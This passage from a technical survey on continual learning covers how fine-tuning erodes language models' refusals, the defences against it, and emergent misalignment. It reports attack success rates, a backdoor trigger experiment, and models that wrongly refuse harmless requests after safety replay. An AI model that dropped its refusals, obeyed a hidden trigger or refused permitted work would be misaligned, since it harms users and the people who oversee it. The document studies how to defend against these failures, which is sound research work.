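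The choice of teacher involves the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity. With the frozen original model as the teacher, training was stable but the student learned less. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, and the slowly moving average worked best.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but seven points better with a 14-billion-weight model. It works poorly for teaching a model a very different way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning. It can also leave models badly overconfident, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

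## Keeping a language model's safety training through later fine-tuning

Near the end of a language model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of refusals or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can weaken its refusals without meaning to.

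### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakens a model's safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples pass through filters, so screening the training data does not solve the problem.

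Newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models on seven datasets, and harmfulness rose every time. These are all small open models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial ones.

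The damage to safety training varies widely, even when models are fine-tuned on the same dataset. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave the plain Llama 2 7B their own safety training on 10,000 examples, and its attack success rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Meta's safety training of the chat model was probably much more thorough, which could explain the gap, but the two studies also used different test requests and training settings.

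Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss to damage in a mechanism that steers harmful requests towards refusals, which would explain why refusals are often recoverable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on a theory by Ji and colleagues in which each dataset pulls the model towards itself in proportion to its size. The pretraining text is vastly larger than the safety data, so the pull towards the pretrained model competes with the safety training. Ji and colleagues also found that models with more safety training deteriorate faster when fine-tuned on harmful data.

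### The KL term in preference training

The most widely used output penalty for language models is part of RLHF itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, with the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the anchor (called the reference model in this literature), and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The second term, averaged over the answers that $\pi$ generates, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$.

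The term keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The human judges rated only the style of the stories, so the term also kept them coherent. Letting the model move further from the reference gave higher rewards but less natural text. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target distance instead and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to reach it.

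The best possible model under this reward has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes KL-penalised RL as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as a prior over texts and the reward as the evidence. EWC instead uses a prior over weights.

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, and a refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0. The best model then refuses 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 94% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. The KL term therefore works against refusals during the first round of safety training, because the reference model does not yet refuse reliably. It protects them only in later training that uses the safety-trained model as the reference. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*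 (2025), the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

It is also uncertain whether the explicit KL penalty helps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, for the same KL divergence, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the quality that the score is meant to measure. Stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold does about as well.

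### Protecting the first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. That fell to 5.4% when the experimenters started its reply with one such refusal phrase. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, and raised the chat model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

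They therefore designed a loss that holds the early tokens near the aligned model's predictions and leaves the later ones almost free:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum runs over the tokens $y_t$ of a training answer, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the loss treats position $t$. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for each token times a weight

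$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + q_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $q_t$ is the new probability of the token divided by its probability under the aligned model. Training starts with $q_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, exactly as in normal fine-tuning. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the weight depends heavily on its position.

| Position in the answer | $\beta_t$ | Weight when $q_t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.48 |
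| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 0.89 |

Learning for tokens two to five therefore almost stops after a modest change. The table below shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The task score is word overlap with the correct output for summaries and database queries, and the share of correct answers for mathematics.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, normal loss | Attack success, constrained loss | Task score, normal | Task score, constrained |
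|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The model started at 25.5 in mathematics, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain while preventing a very small loss of safety. Gemma 7B had no such reduction in its gain, but harmless fine-tuning had barely weakened its refusals even without the constraint.

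*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity instead of position. It compares Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with its base version on harmful questions, picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those during fine-tuning.

### Proximal terms and Fisher-weighted penalties

A weight penalty can also hold a model near its safety-trained version. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between training on safety examples, with loss $f$, and on the user's data, with loss $h$:

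$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \, f(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \, h(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The added term, known in optimisation as a proximal term, is the uniform penalty with a moving anchor. It keeps the weights in each stage near those where the previous stage ended. Huang and colleagues added it because alternation alone worked badly when most of the steps went to the user's data. With 10% harmful data in the mix, the share of harmful answers was 46.0% when the two stages had equal numbers of steps, 48.4% when safety training got a tenth of the steps, and 51.6% without safety training. The penalty lowered this share by up to 6.5 points compared with alternation alone and reduced accuracy on the user's task by at most 0.4 points. The method needs safety data during fine-tuning, so it is partly a form of replay.

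Alssum and colleagues tested standard continual learning methods on the same problem. Their version of EWC uses the safety-trained weights as the anchor, with importances from the safety training:

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Their version of Learning without Forgetting (LwF) compares the two models' last hidden layers $h$ on the user's inputs:

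$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\, \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^{\text{safe}}}(x) \rVert^2$$

They also tried Dark Experience Replay (DER), which keeps the model's logits close to stored values on a few saved safety examples. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task, after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Method | Mathematics | Film review sentiment | Programming |
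|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC was too weak on mathematics and too strong on programming. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task, and one value of $\lambda$ probably could not suit both. The output penalties did better than EWC on both safety and task score in programming. In mathematics they kept far more safety, with a slightly lower task score.

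LwF failed when the user's data contained many harmful examples. On the mathematics task, its attack success rate was 55.6% with 20% harmful data, compared with 3.5% for DER. Its reported rate with 10% harmful data was only 2.7%, but on all three tasks LwF's rates for 10% harmful data are identical to those for clean data. This looks like a copying error, so it is uncertain how much harmful data it takes for LwF to fail.

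Springer and colleagues question whether any measurement taken at the aligned model can protect it. As in EWC, they approximate the rise in loss on the safe behaviour after a weight change $\Delta\theta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix. A few directions account for most of $F$, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task should rarely point along them. But training can turn towards them as it proceeds. Let $u$ be a direction that matters for refusals and $v$ one that doesn't, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-v - uv$. The slope along $u$ is $-v$, so $u$ is still at first and starts to move as $v$ grows. After a short training time $t$, $v \approx t$ and $u \approx t^2/2$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda u^2$, where $\lambda$ is the Fisher value along $u$, it has risen by about $\lambda t^4/8$. Springer and colleagues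 prove this fourth-power growth in general, which could explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly.

They conclude that existing defences cannot detect the effect. This is a fair criticism of methods that remove dangerous directions from the update once, at the start. It applies less to EWC, whose penalty acts at every step: in the example it pulls $u$ back as soon as it moves. The proof also covers only the early part of training and assumes that the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. They could not measure this bending because it takes too much computation, but they did measure a compressed version of $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ after fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, this measure separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from the harmless ones, which supports EWC's choice of distance, but with LoRA it did not.

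*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining the weights alone is not enough to preserve safety training, and adds a constraint on the model's internal signals.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm to someone asking for everyday advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Losing safety training may partly explain it, because fine-tuning on harmless data can cause a milder form. But other researchers have found a direction in the model's internal activations that controls the behaviour, so forgetting is probably not the full explanation.

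*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared four defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models.

1. **KL penalty.** The loss is $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the original model and the divergence covers the customer's own training data. With LoRA this needs almost no extra memory, since switching off the small matrices restores the original model.
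2. **Feature-distance penalty (LDIFS).** The loss is $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert^2$, where $x$ collects the model's internal signals at every fifth layer.
3. **Projection (SafeLoRA).** For each layer, the method computes $V = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, the change that safety and instruction training made, and the matrix $C = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert$. After fine-tuning, it replaces the LoRA update $W$ with $CW$ wherever the two point in sufficiently different directions.
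4. **Interleaved safe data.** The customer's data gets an extra 5% of ordinary, harmless conversations.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 0.1% before fine-tuning.

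| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Feature distance | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.2 | 19.7 | 5.8 | 15.6 |
| Interleaved safe data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The KL penalty removed 91.5% of the harm on average, and interleaving removed 87.1%. The feature-distance penalty did almost nothing at any strength between 0.01 and 1. Results were similar for a model with 32 billion weights. After fine-tuning on harmful legal data, 40.8% of its answers were harmful without a defence and 5.8% with the KL penalty. Interleaving made some answers less coherent. On the security data, 26% of answers were incoherent with interleaving, compared with 19% without a defence and 2% with the KL penalty.

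The KL penalty has a narrow useful range. On the legal data, Kaczér and colleagues also recorded how often the model gave the bad legal advice it had trained on, as a sign of how much it had learned.

| $\lambda$ | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| 0.03 | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

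On the code data, $\lambda = 0.03$ was enough to cut general harm from 4.0% to 0.5%, with hardly any loss of learning. The experimenters used these results to choose $\lambda = 0.1$ for the comparison, so a company that had to set $\lambda$ in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Two harmless tasks tested how much the defences interfere with legitimate customers. One was arithmetic in which the symbols change meaning (for example, + means multiply and × means add). The other was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

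| Defence | Ordinary arithmetic | + and × swapped | All four symbols changed | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | 37.0 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Feature distance | 36.0 | 29.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 40.1 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 43.8 |
| Interleaved safe data | 36.2 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 43.9 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned Faroese as well as before but never learned the new symbols. Kaczér and colleagues blame how far the new task was from the model's original behaviour. But the formula alone does not imply complete failure. If the original model gives a token a probability of one in ten thousand and there is only one alternative, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss is lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of about 89%. The code may have weighted the penalty more heavily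 than the formula does, for instance by summing it over tokens while averaging the task loss, or one pass through the data may have been too little training.

A 2026 revision drops SafeLoRA and adds two other defences. Persona vectors push the model's internal signals towards a harmful character during training, so that training moves the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant" and leaves this instruction out afterwards. Persona vectors reduced general harm in the larger model to 1.2% or less on every dataset, but the model also learned much less of the legal, medical and security data.

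The revision also measures the effect on accuracy in reinforcement learning, using a model with three billion weights trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 78.3% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 61.3% |
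| Persona vector, full strength | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| 5% interleaved safe data | 91.3% |

Even when a KL penalty works, its protection may not last. In a separate 2025 study, Turner and colleagues used one while training a model on a narrow harmful task. The model learned the task without becoming harmful more broadly, but a little further training without the penalty made it broadly harmful.

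### Faults in the anchor

A penalty pulls the model towards its anchor, whether the anchor behaves well or badly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises this problem with the KL penalty used in RLHF. The anchor there is typically a model pretrained on internet text, which contains prejudices about groups of people, and these can persist through RLHF.

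*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the distortion is built into the formula. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, so that A's reward is higher by $\log 1.5$, and the reference model gives A 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1.5}{0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8} \approx 27\%$$

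If the reference model never gives a particular answer, no reward can make a model trained with a KL penalty give it. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance does not remove this bias towards the reference.

Protecting the first tokens of a reply has a similar drawback, because it also preserves the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues criticise. When they started Llama 2 7B Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued the harmful answer in 42.1% of cases, and protecting the first tokens does not fix this. Further training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal cut the rate to 2.8%, and this training is meant to move the model away from its anchor.

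The failed arithmetic task is the clearest evidence that an anchor can block a correction, since the model had to unlearn a firm habit. Excessive caution is a more practical case. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples. The unprotected model then refused 1.3% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the model trained with LwF refused 3.0% and the one trained with DER refused 14.4%. The researchers suspect that the replayed safety examples make a model more sensitive to anything resembling harm. Removing wrong refusals while keeping the right ones may be difficult. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models to answer harmless requests that they had wrongly refused, and investigates when this training also leads them to answer harmful ones.

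One reply is that dropping the penalty causes other faults. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a model that maximises reward alone always gives the highest-scoring answer. In the example, it would always give A, although 40% of people prefer B. The same survey describes methods that average over several reference models or use none. A developer can also replace the reference with a newer checkpoint that has passed safety tests, but any errors in that checkpoint then become part of the reference.

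Another response is to make the penalty selective. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL term by the original model's certainty at each token, leaving the new model free to explore where the original was unsure. This method outperformed the standard penalty on addition problems. It would not help with faults the original model is confident about, and the paper acknowledges that it does not address overconfidence.

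EWC and DER can be selective in a different way, because they protect only the behaviour in the examples used to compute the importances or fill the memory. *Act on What You See* (2026) does this for a robot that has learned to move politely among people and must then learn to brake before collisions. The second stage computes the EWC importances only from scenes where the robot was in no danger, so the penalty does not deliberately protect its old behaviour in dangerous scenes. Safe and dangerous scenes still share weights, so the penalty can hinder learning to brake where a weight matters to both.

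## Penalties compared with replay and architectural methods

How penalties compare with replay and architectural methods depends most on whether the network receives a task label at test time. Replay reuses old data or imitations of it, and architectural methods give each task its own weights.

### What each method stores

A fixed-size replay buffer keeps storage constant, but each task's share shrinks as tasks are added. A buffer of 5,000 examples holds 500 per task after ten tasks and 50 after a hundred.

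Generated replay trains the network on samples from a model of the old data. Early versions needed a separate generator, but a language model can generate its own samples. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the same special token at the start of every training text. Before each new task, they prompted the previous model with that token alone and sampled 300 texts, which tend to resemble the texts it has learned. The method stores no text between tasks, but errors can build up because each model trains on text the previous one generated.

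Among architectural methods, PackNet locks a fraction of the free weights after each task, those with the largest values, and leaves the rest for later tasks. If every task locks half of the free weights, the first task gets 50% of the network and the tenth gets 0.1%. Hard attention to the task (HAT) instead learns a gate for each channel and blocks later changes to the weights behind the open gates. Progressive networks add a new column of layers for every task and freeze the old columns. Other methods add a small adapter for each task, such as a pair of LoRA matrices, and freeze the old adapters.

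| Method | Stored besides the current network | Growth with the number of tasks | Old data | Task label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty, single anchor | Old weights, importances | None | Not needed | Optional, but matters greatly |
| Output penalty on new inputs | Old network | None | Not needed | Optional, but matters greatly |
| Stored replay | Buffer of examples | None if the buffer has a fixed size | Needed | Optional |
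| Generated replay | Old network or a generator | None | Not needed | Optional |
| Masks | One mask per task | Free weights run out | Not needed | Needed |
| Added columns | All old columns | One column per task | Not needed | Needed |
| One adapter per task | All old adapters | One adapter per task | Not needed | Needed, unless the method adds the adapters together |

Weight penalties do not always use less memory than replay. In the radar study by Rabie and colleagues, the network took up 14.8 MB. On top of that, EWC needed 44.4 MB, Synaptic Intelligence (SI) needed 59.2 MB, and a replay buffer of 5,120 radar signals needed 20.1 MB. Their version of EWC stores three numbers per weight. If it stored only an anchor and an importance value for each weight, it would need 29.6 MB, which is still more than the buffer.

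Whether a penalty or replay needs less memory depends on how large the network is compared with one example. The 28 GB that EWC adds to a seven-billion-weight language model would hold about seven billion tokens of old text at four bytes each. Video examples are much larger. Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forget Less, Retain More* that one minute of video takes as much space as 1,800 images and may still represent only one example of one class. When inputs are small and the network is large, the main advantage of a penalty is that it works even if keeping the old data is not allowed.

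The methods differ less in computing time. Most of the replay and penalty methods in the radar study took 1.2 to 2 times as long as plain fine-tuning. When training made a single pass over the data, PackNet was the slowest because it has to retrain the network after each round of locking.

### Why weight penalties fail in class-incremental learning

Suppose a network has learned classes 0 and 1 and now trains on classes 2 and 3, with one output layer for all four. For an old image of a 0, the logits of classes 0 and 1 are 5 and 0. Every new example is labelled 2 or 3, so training can easily reduce the new loss by raising the logits of those two classes for every input. Suppose it raises both to 6 on the old image.

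If the network is told that the image comes from the first task, it compares only the scores for classes 0 and 1, which are 5 and 0, and gives class 0 a probability of 99.3%, as before. If it must choose among all four classes, it also compares the scores for classes 2 and 3, which are both 6. The probability of class 0 falls to about 16%, and the network predicts class 2 or 3.

EWC does not penalise changes to the output weights for classes 2 and 3, because those weights did not exist when the old task ended and so have zero importance. Increasing $\lambda$ does not help, since it only multiplies that zero. The network can still tell 0 from 1 as well as before. But it was never trained on old and new images together, so training did not correct new-class scores that were too high on old images.

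Lowering the new scores by a constant would fix this example. It would not be enough if the network's features did not separate class 1 from class 2, and no training example has ever required them to. Hess and colleagues' frozen copies showed the same limit, since they lost no features but still performed worse than joint training.

A comparison in the radar study nearly isolates this cause. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores old examples but never trains on them. It uses them to compute the gradient of each old task's loss, and adjusts any step that would raise one of those losses. Ring replay trains directly on the examples in the same buffer, which is divided equally among the tasks. GEM scored higher than ring replay when the task was known (62.8% against 57.1%), but far lower in class-incremental learning (2.4% against 32.4%). Blocking harmful steps protected distinctions the network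 had already learned, but apparently did not teach it to separate old classes from new ones.

### Results from 2022 to 2026

In the 2022 Split MNIST results of van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, a network with no protection against forgetting scored 15 points below joint training in task-incremental learning, 38 in domain-incremental and 78 in class-incremental. EWC can close nearly all of the task-incremental gap. Rabie and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the finding that weight penalties do almost nothing to close the class-incremental gap, and they found the same for radar signals.

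The table shows their F1 scores in percent after a single pass over ten tasks, along with each method's total memory including the network.

| Method | Task known | Class-incremental | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.2 | 0.4 | – |
| SI | 51.3 | 0.7 | 74.0 |
| EWC | 51.3 | 0.4 | 59.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 52.8 | 4.5 | 29.6 |
| HAT | 50.3 | – | 29.8 |
| PackNet | 51.4 | – | 33.3 |
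| Ring replay | 57.1 | 32.4 | 35.0 |
| Reservoir replay | 59.1 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| GEM | 62.8 | 2.4 | 182.8 |
| Joint training | 68.1 | 69.8 | – |

When the task is known, EWC more than doubles the score of the unprotected network, and the masks do no better than EWC. PackNet forgot nothing but still finished 17 points below joint training, so its weakness was in learning later tasks. A strong weight penalty has the same weakness.

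Joint training scores about the same in both columns, so the difficulty comes from learning the 54 classes one after another, not from sharing a single output layer among them. Reservoir replay closed 81% of the gap to joint training when the task was known and 47% when it was not. Noise does not explain the remaining gap, since the best class-incremental methods scored lower on the clearest signals than joint training did on the noisiest.

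Li and colleagues used LibContinual to compare the families of methods on images in two class-incremental tests. The first was a single pass over CIFAR-100, and the second was the five-dataset sequence on which shuffling the classes among the tasks had helped LwF. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Starting network | CIFAR-100, one pass | Five datasets, one per task | Five datasets, classes shuffled |
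|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Untrained | 5.3 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| LwF | Untrained | 9.2 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| iCaRL (replay) | Untrained | 16.2 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| ER-ACE (replay) | Untrained | 24.7 | 85.9 | 82.7 |
| InfLoRA (one adapter per task) | Pretrained | 83.0 | 83.7 | 57.1 |
| MoE-Adapter (shared pool of adapters) | Pretrained | 79.4 | 52.9 | 76.8 |
| RanPAC (frozen features) | Pretrained | 88.1 | 87.1 | 58.0 |

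On CIFAR-100, the pretrained starting point matters far more than the method. On the five datasets, the two replay methods do well when trained from scratch, and shuffling the classes across tasks changes their scores by about three points at most. The same shuffling lowers InfLoRA's score by 27 points and RanPAC's by 29, but raises MoE-Adapter's by 24. Li and colleagues suggest that some methods rely on the classes within a task being similar, whereas MoE-Adapter can send dissimilar classes to different adapters. The ranking of adapter methods on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

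### How fair the comparisons are

Some papers report accuracy after the last task, and others report the average of the accuracies after every task, which includes the easy early stages. In the single-pass test on CIFAR-10, EWC's final accuracy was 10.0% and its average accuracy was 35.9%. When Li and colleagues checked their software against published results, they used final accuracy for EWC and average accuracy for LwF and iCaRL, to match the measure each source had reported. Their CIFAR-100 scores of 11.0% for EWC and 44.9% for LwF are therefore not comparable.

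Li and colleagues also compared methods by how many megabytes each one stores in addition to its network. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB, while EWC and LwF stayed among the weakest methods. But a CIFAR-10 image is about 3 KB, so 100 MB can hold roughly 33,000 of the 50,000 training images, which makes replay on that scale close to retraining on everything. The results at 4 MB, or about 1,300 images, better show what replay can do when storage is scarce.

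More memory did not always help the pretrained methods much. RanPAC reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB of storage. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, increasing RanPAC's storage from 16 MB to 439 MB raised its accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%. These storage figures exclude the network itself, which takes up about 2 MB for the ResNet-32 used for EWC and about 340 MB for a pretrained ViT-B/16.

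A pretrained network has already been trained on many classes together, which class-incremental training does not provide. Some of the "new" classes may also have appeared in pretraining. For example, all the classes in ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, the usual source of pretraining images.

LibContinual did not test a weight penalty on a pretrained network, so its results cannot show whether penalties do poorly because of the method itself or because the network was not pretrained. Zheng and colleagues' EWC-LoRA reached 87.9% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. On the same ten-task split, also with several passes over the data, Li and colleagues measured 86.5% for InfLoRA and 91.8% for RanPAC. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, but it places EWC-LoRA among the better adapter methods. Neither LibContinual nor the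 radar study included EWC-DR, which made large class-incremental gains over plain EWC even without pretraining.

Rabie and colleagues chose each method's settings on a trial sequence of four tasks, one from each of their four datasets. They kept the trial signals out of the main experiment, but the settings still drew on information about later data that a real continual learner would not have. This probably favoured the penalties. They chose EWC's $\lambda$ from values between 1 and $10^9$, and the best was $10^7$ with the task known and $10^6$ without. Plain replay had no settings of its own to tune beyond the buffer and batch sizes that all replay methods shared, but it still beat EWC.

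Settings chosen in a short trial can also work poorly on a longer sequence of tasks. The PackNet setting that worked best over four tasks froze 80% of the free weights for each task. Taken literally, that rule leaves about two of the network's 3.7 million weights free for the tenth task, so the later tasks must have relied on frozen weights and their own output layers.

### Adding a penalty to replay

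Penalties and replay protect old tasks in different ways, so they might work better together. Alssum and colleagues tested this in class-incremental learning by adding one loss term at a time to plain replay and to Dark Experience Replay (DER), which also matches stored logits. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with 1,000 stored images for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Added term | Replay, CIFAR-100 | DER, CIFAR-100 | Replay, Tiny ImageNet | DER, Tiny ImageNet |
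|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 42.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| EWC | 31.4 | 19.5 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| SI | 29.0 | 42.3 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Information maximisation | 39.8 | 48.7 | 27.0 | 33.3 |

Adding EWC to plain replay raised accuracy slightly on one dataset and lowered it slightly on the other, but adding it to DER cut accuracy by more than half. An ordinary trade-off between stability and plasticity doesn't seem to explain this drop. An overly strong penalty should reduce forgetting and hinder new learning, but adding EWC to DER on CIFAR-100 increased forgetting from 46.5 to 72.0 points. Accuracy also hardly improved when the buffer grew from 500 images to 2,000.

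Unstable training may explain the result, since a few very large importances can make the weights overshoot the anchor, as Maltoni and Lomonaco warned. Alssum and colleagues gave every added term a weight of 0.5 and reported no search for EWC's own $\lambda$, whose best value varies by orders of magnitude between set-ups. Their printed formula for SI also omits the distance from the anchor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that weight penalties and replay conflict.

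Information maximisation, their own proposal, helped in every case they tried. For each batch of new examples it adds

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(x))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ and $H$ is its entropy, which is low for a confident prediction and high for one spread over many classes. Minimising the expression makes each prediction confident while keeping the average prediction spread over all the classes. Alssum and colleagues intend this to stop the network from favouring the latest classes, the problem in the example with four classes. Applying the term only to stored examples gave 28.9% with plain replay on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than not using it, which fits that explanation because the bias comes from the new data.

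This term never compares the network with its earlier version, so its success doesn't show that penalties on change add much to replay.

Output penalties on stored examples have better support. Rabie and colleagues added or removed one component at a time, ran each version with at least six random seeds and corrected for multiple comparisons. Adding a KL penalty to GEM raised its score by 2.8 points with one pass over the data and 4.2 with five. Combining the penalty with a buffer that is always full gave 66.2% with one pass and 74.2% with five when the task was known. The five-pass result slightly exceeds the 73.0% from joint training, so joint training is a benchmark rather than a strict upper limit.

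No combination came close to joint training in class-incremental learning. The best one used a KL penalty and trained on all of its stored examples, drawn from a single buffer shared by all tasks. It reached 41.1% with one pass and 48.2% with five, 24 to 29 points below joint training. Dividing the buffer by task lowered plain replay's score by 4.5 points with five passes, and keeping the divided buffer full recovered only about half of that loss.

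### A hundred tasks in a row

Zhang and colleagues combined a weight penalty, an output penalty, generated replay and a rule for handling LoRA updates in one experiment. A language model with four billion weights memorised the answers to 100 sets of questions, one set after another, without keeping old examples or receiving task labels. One dataset paired random six-character codes with four-character values, another contained invented facts, and the third contained real questions that the model had failed to answer before training. The test used the same questions as training, so it measured recall and not understanding.

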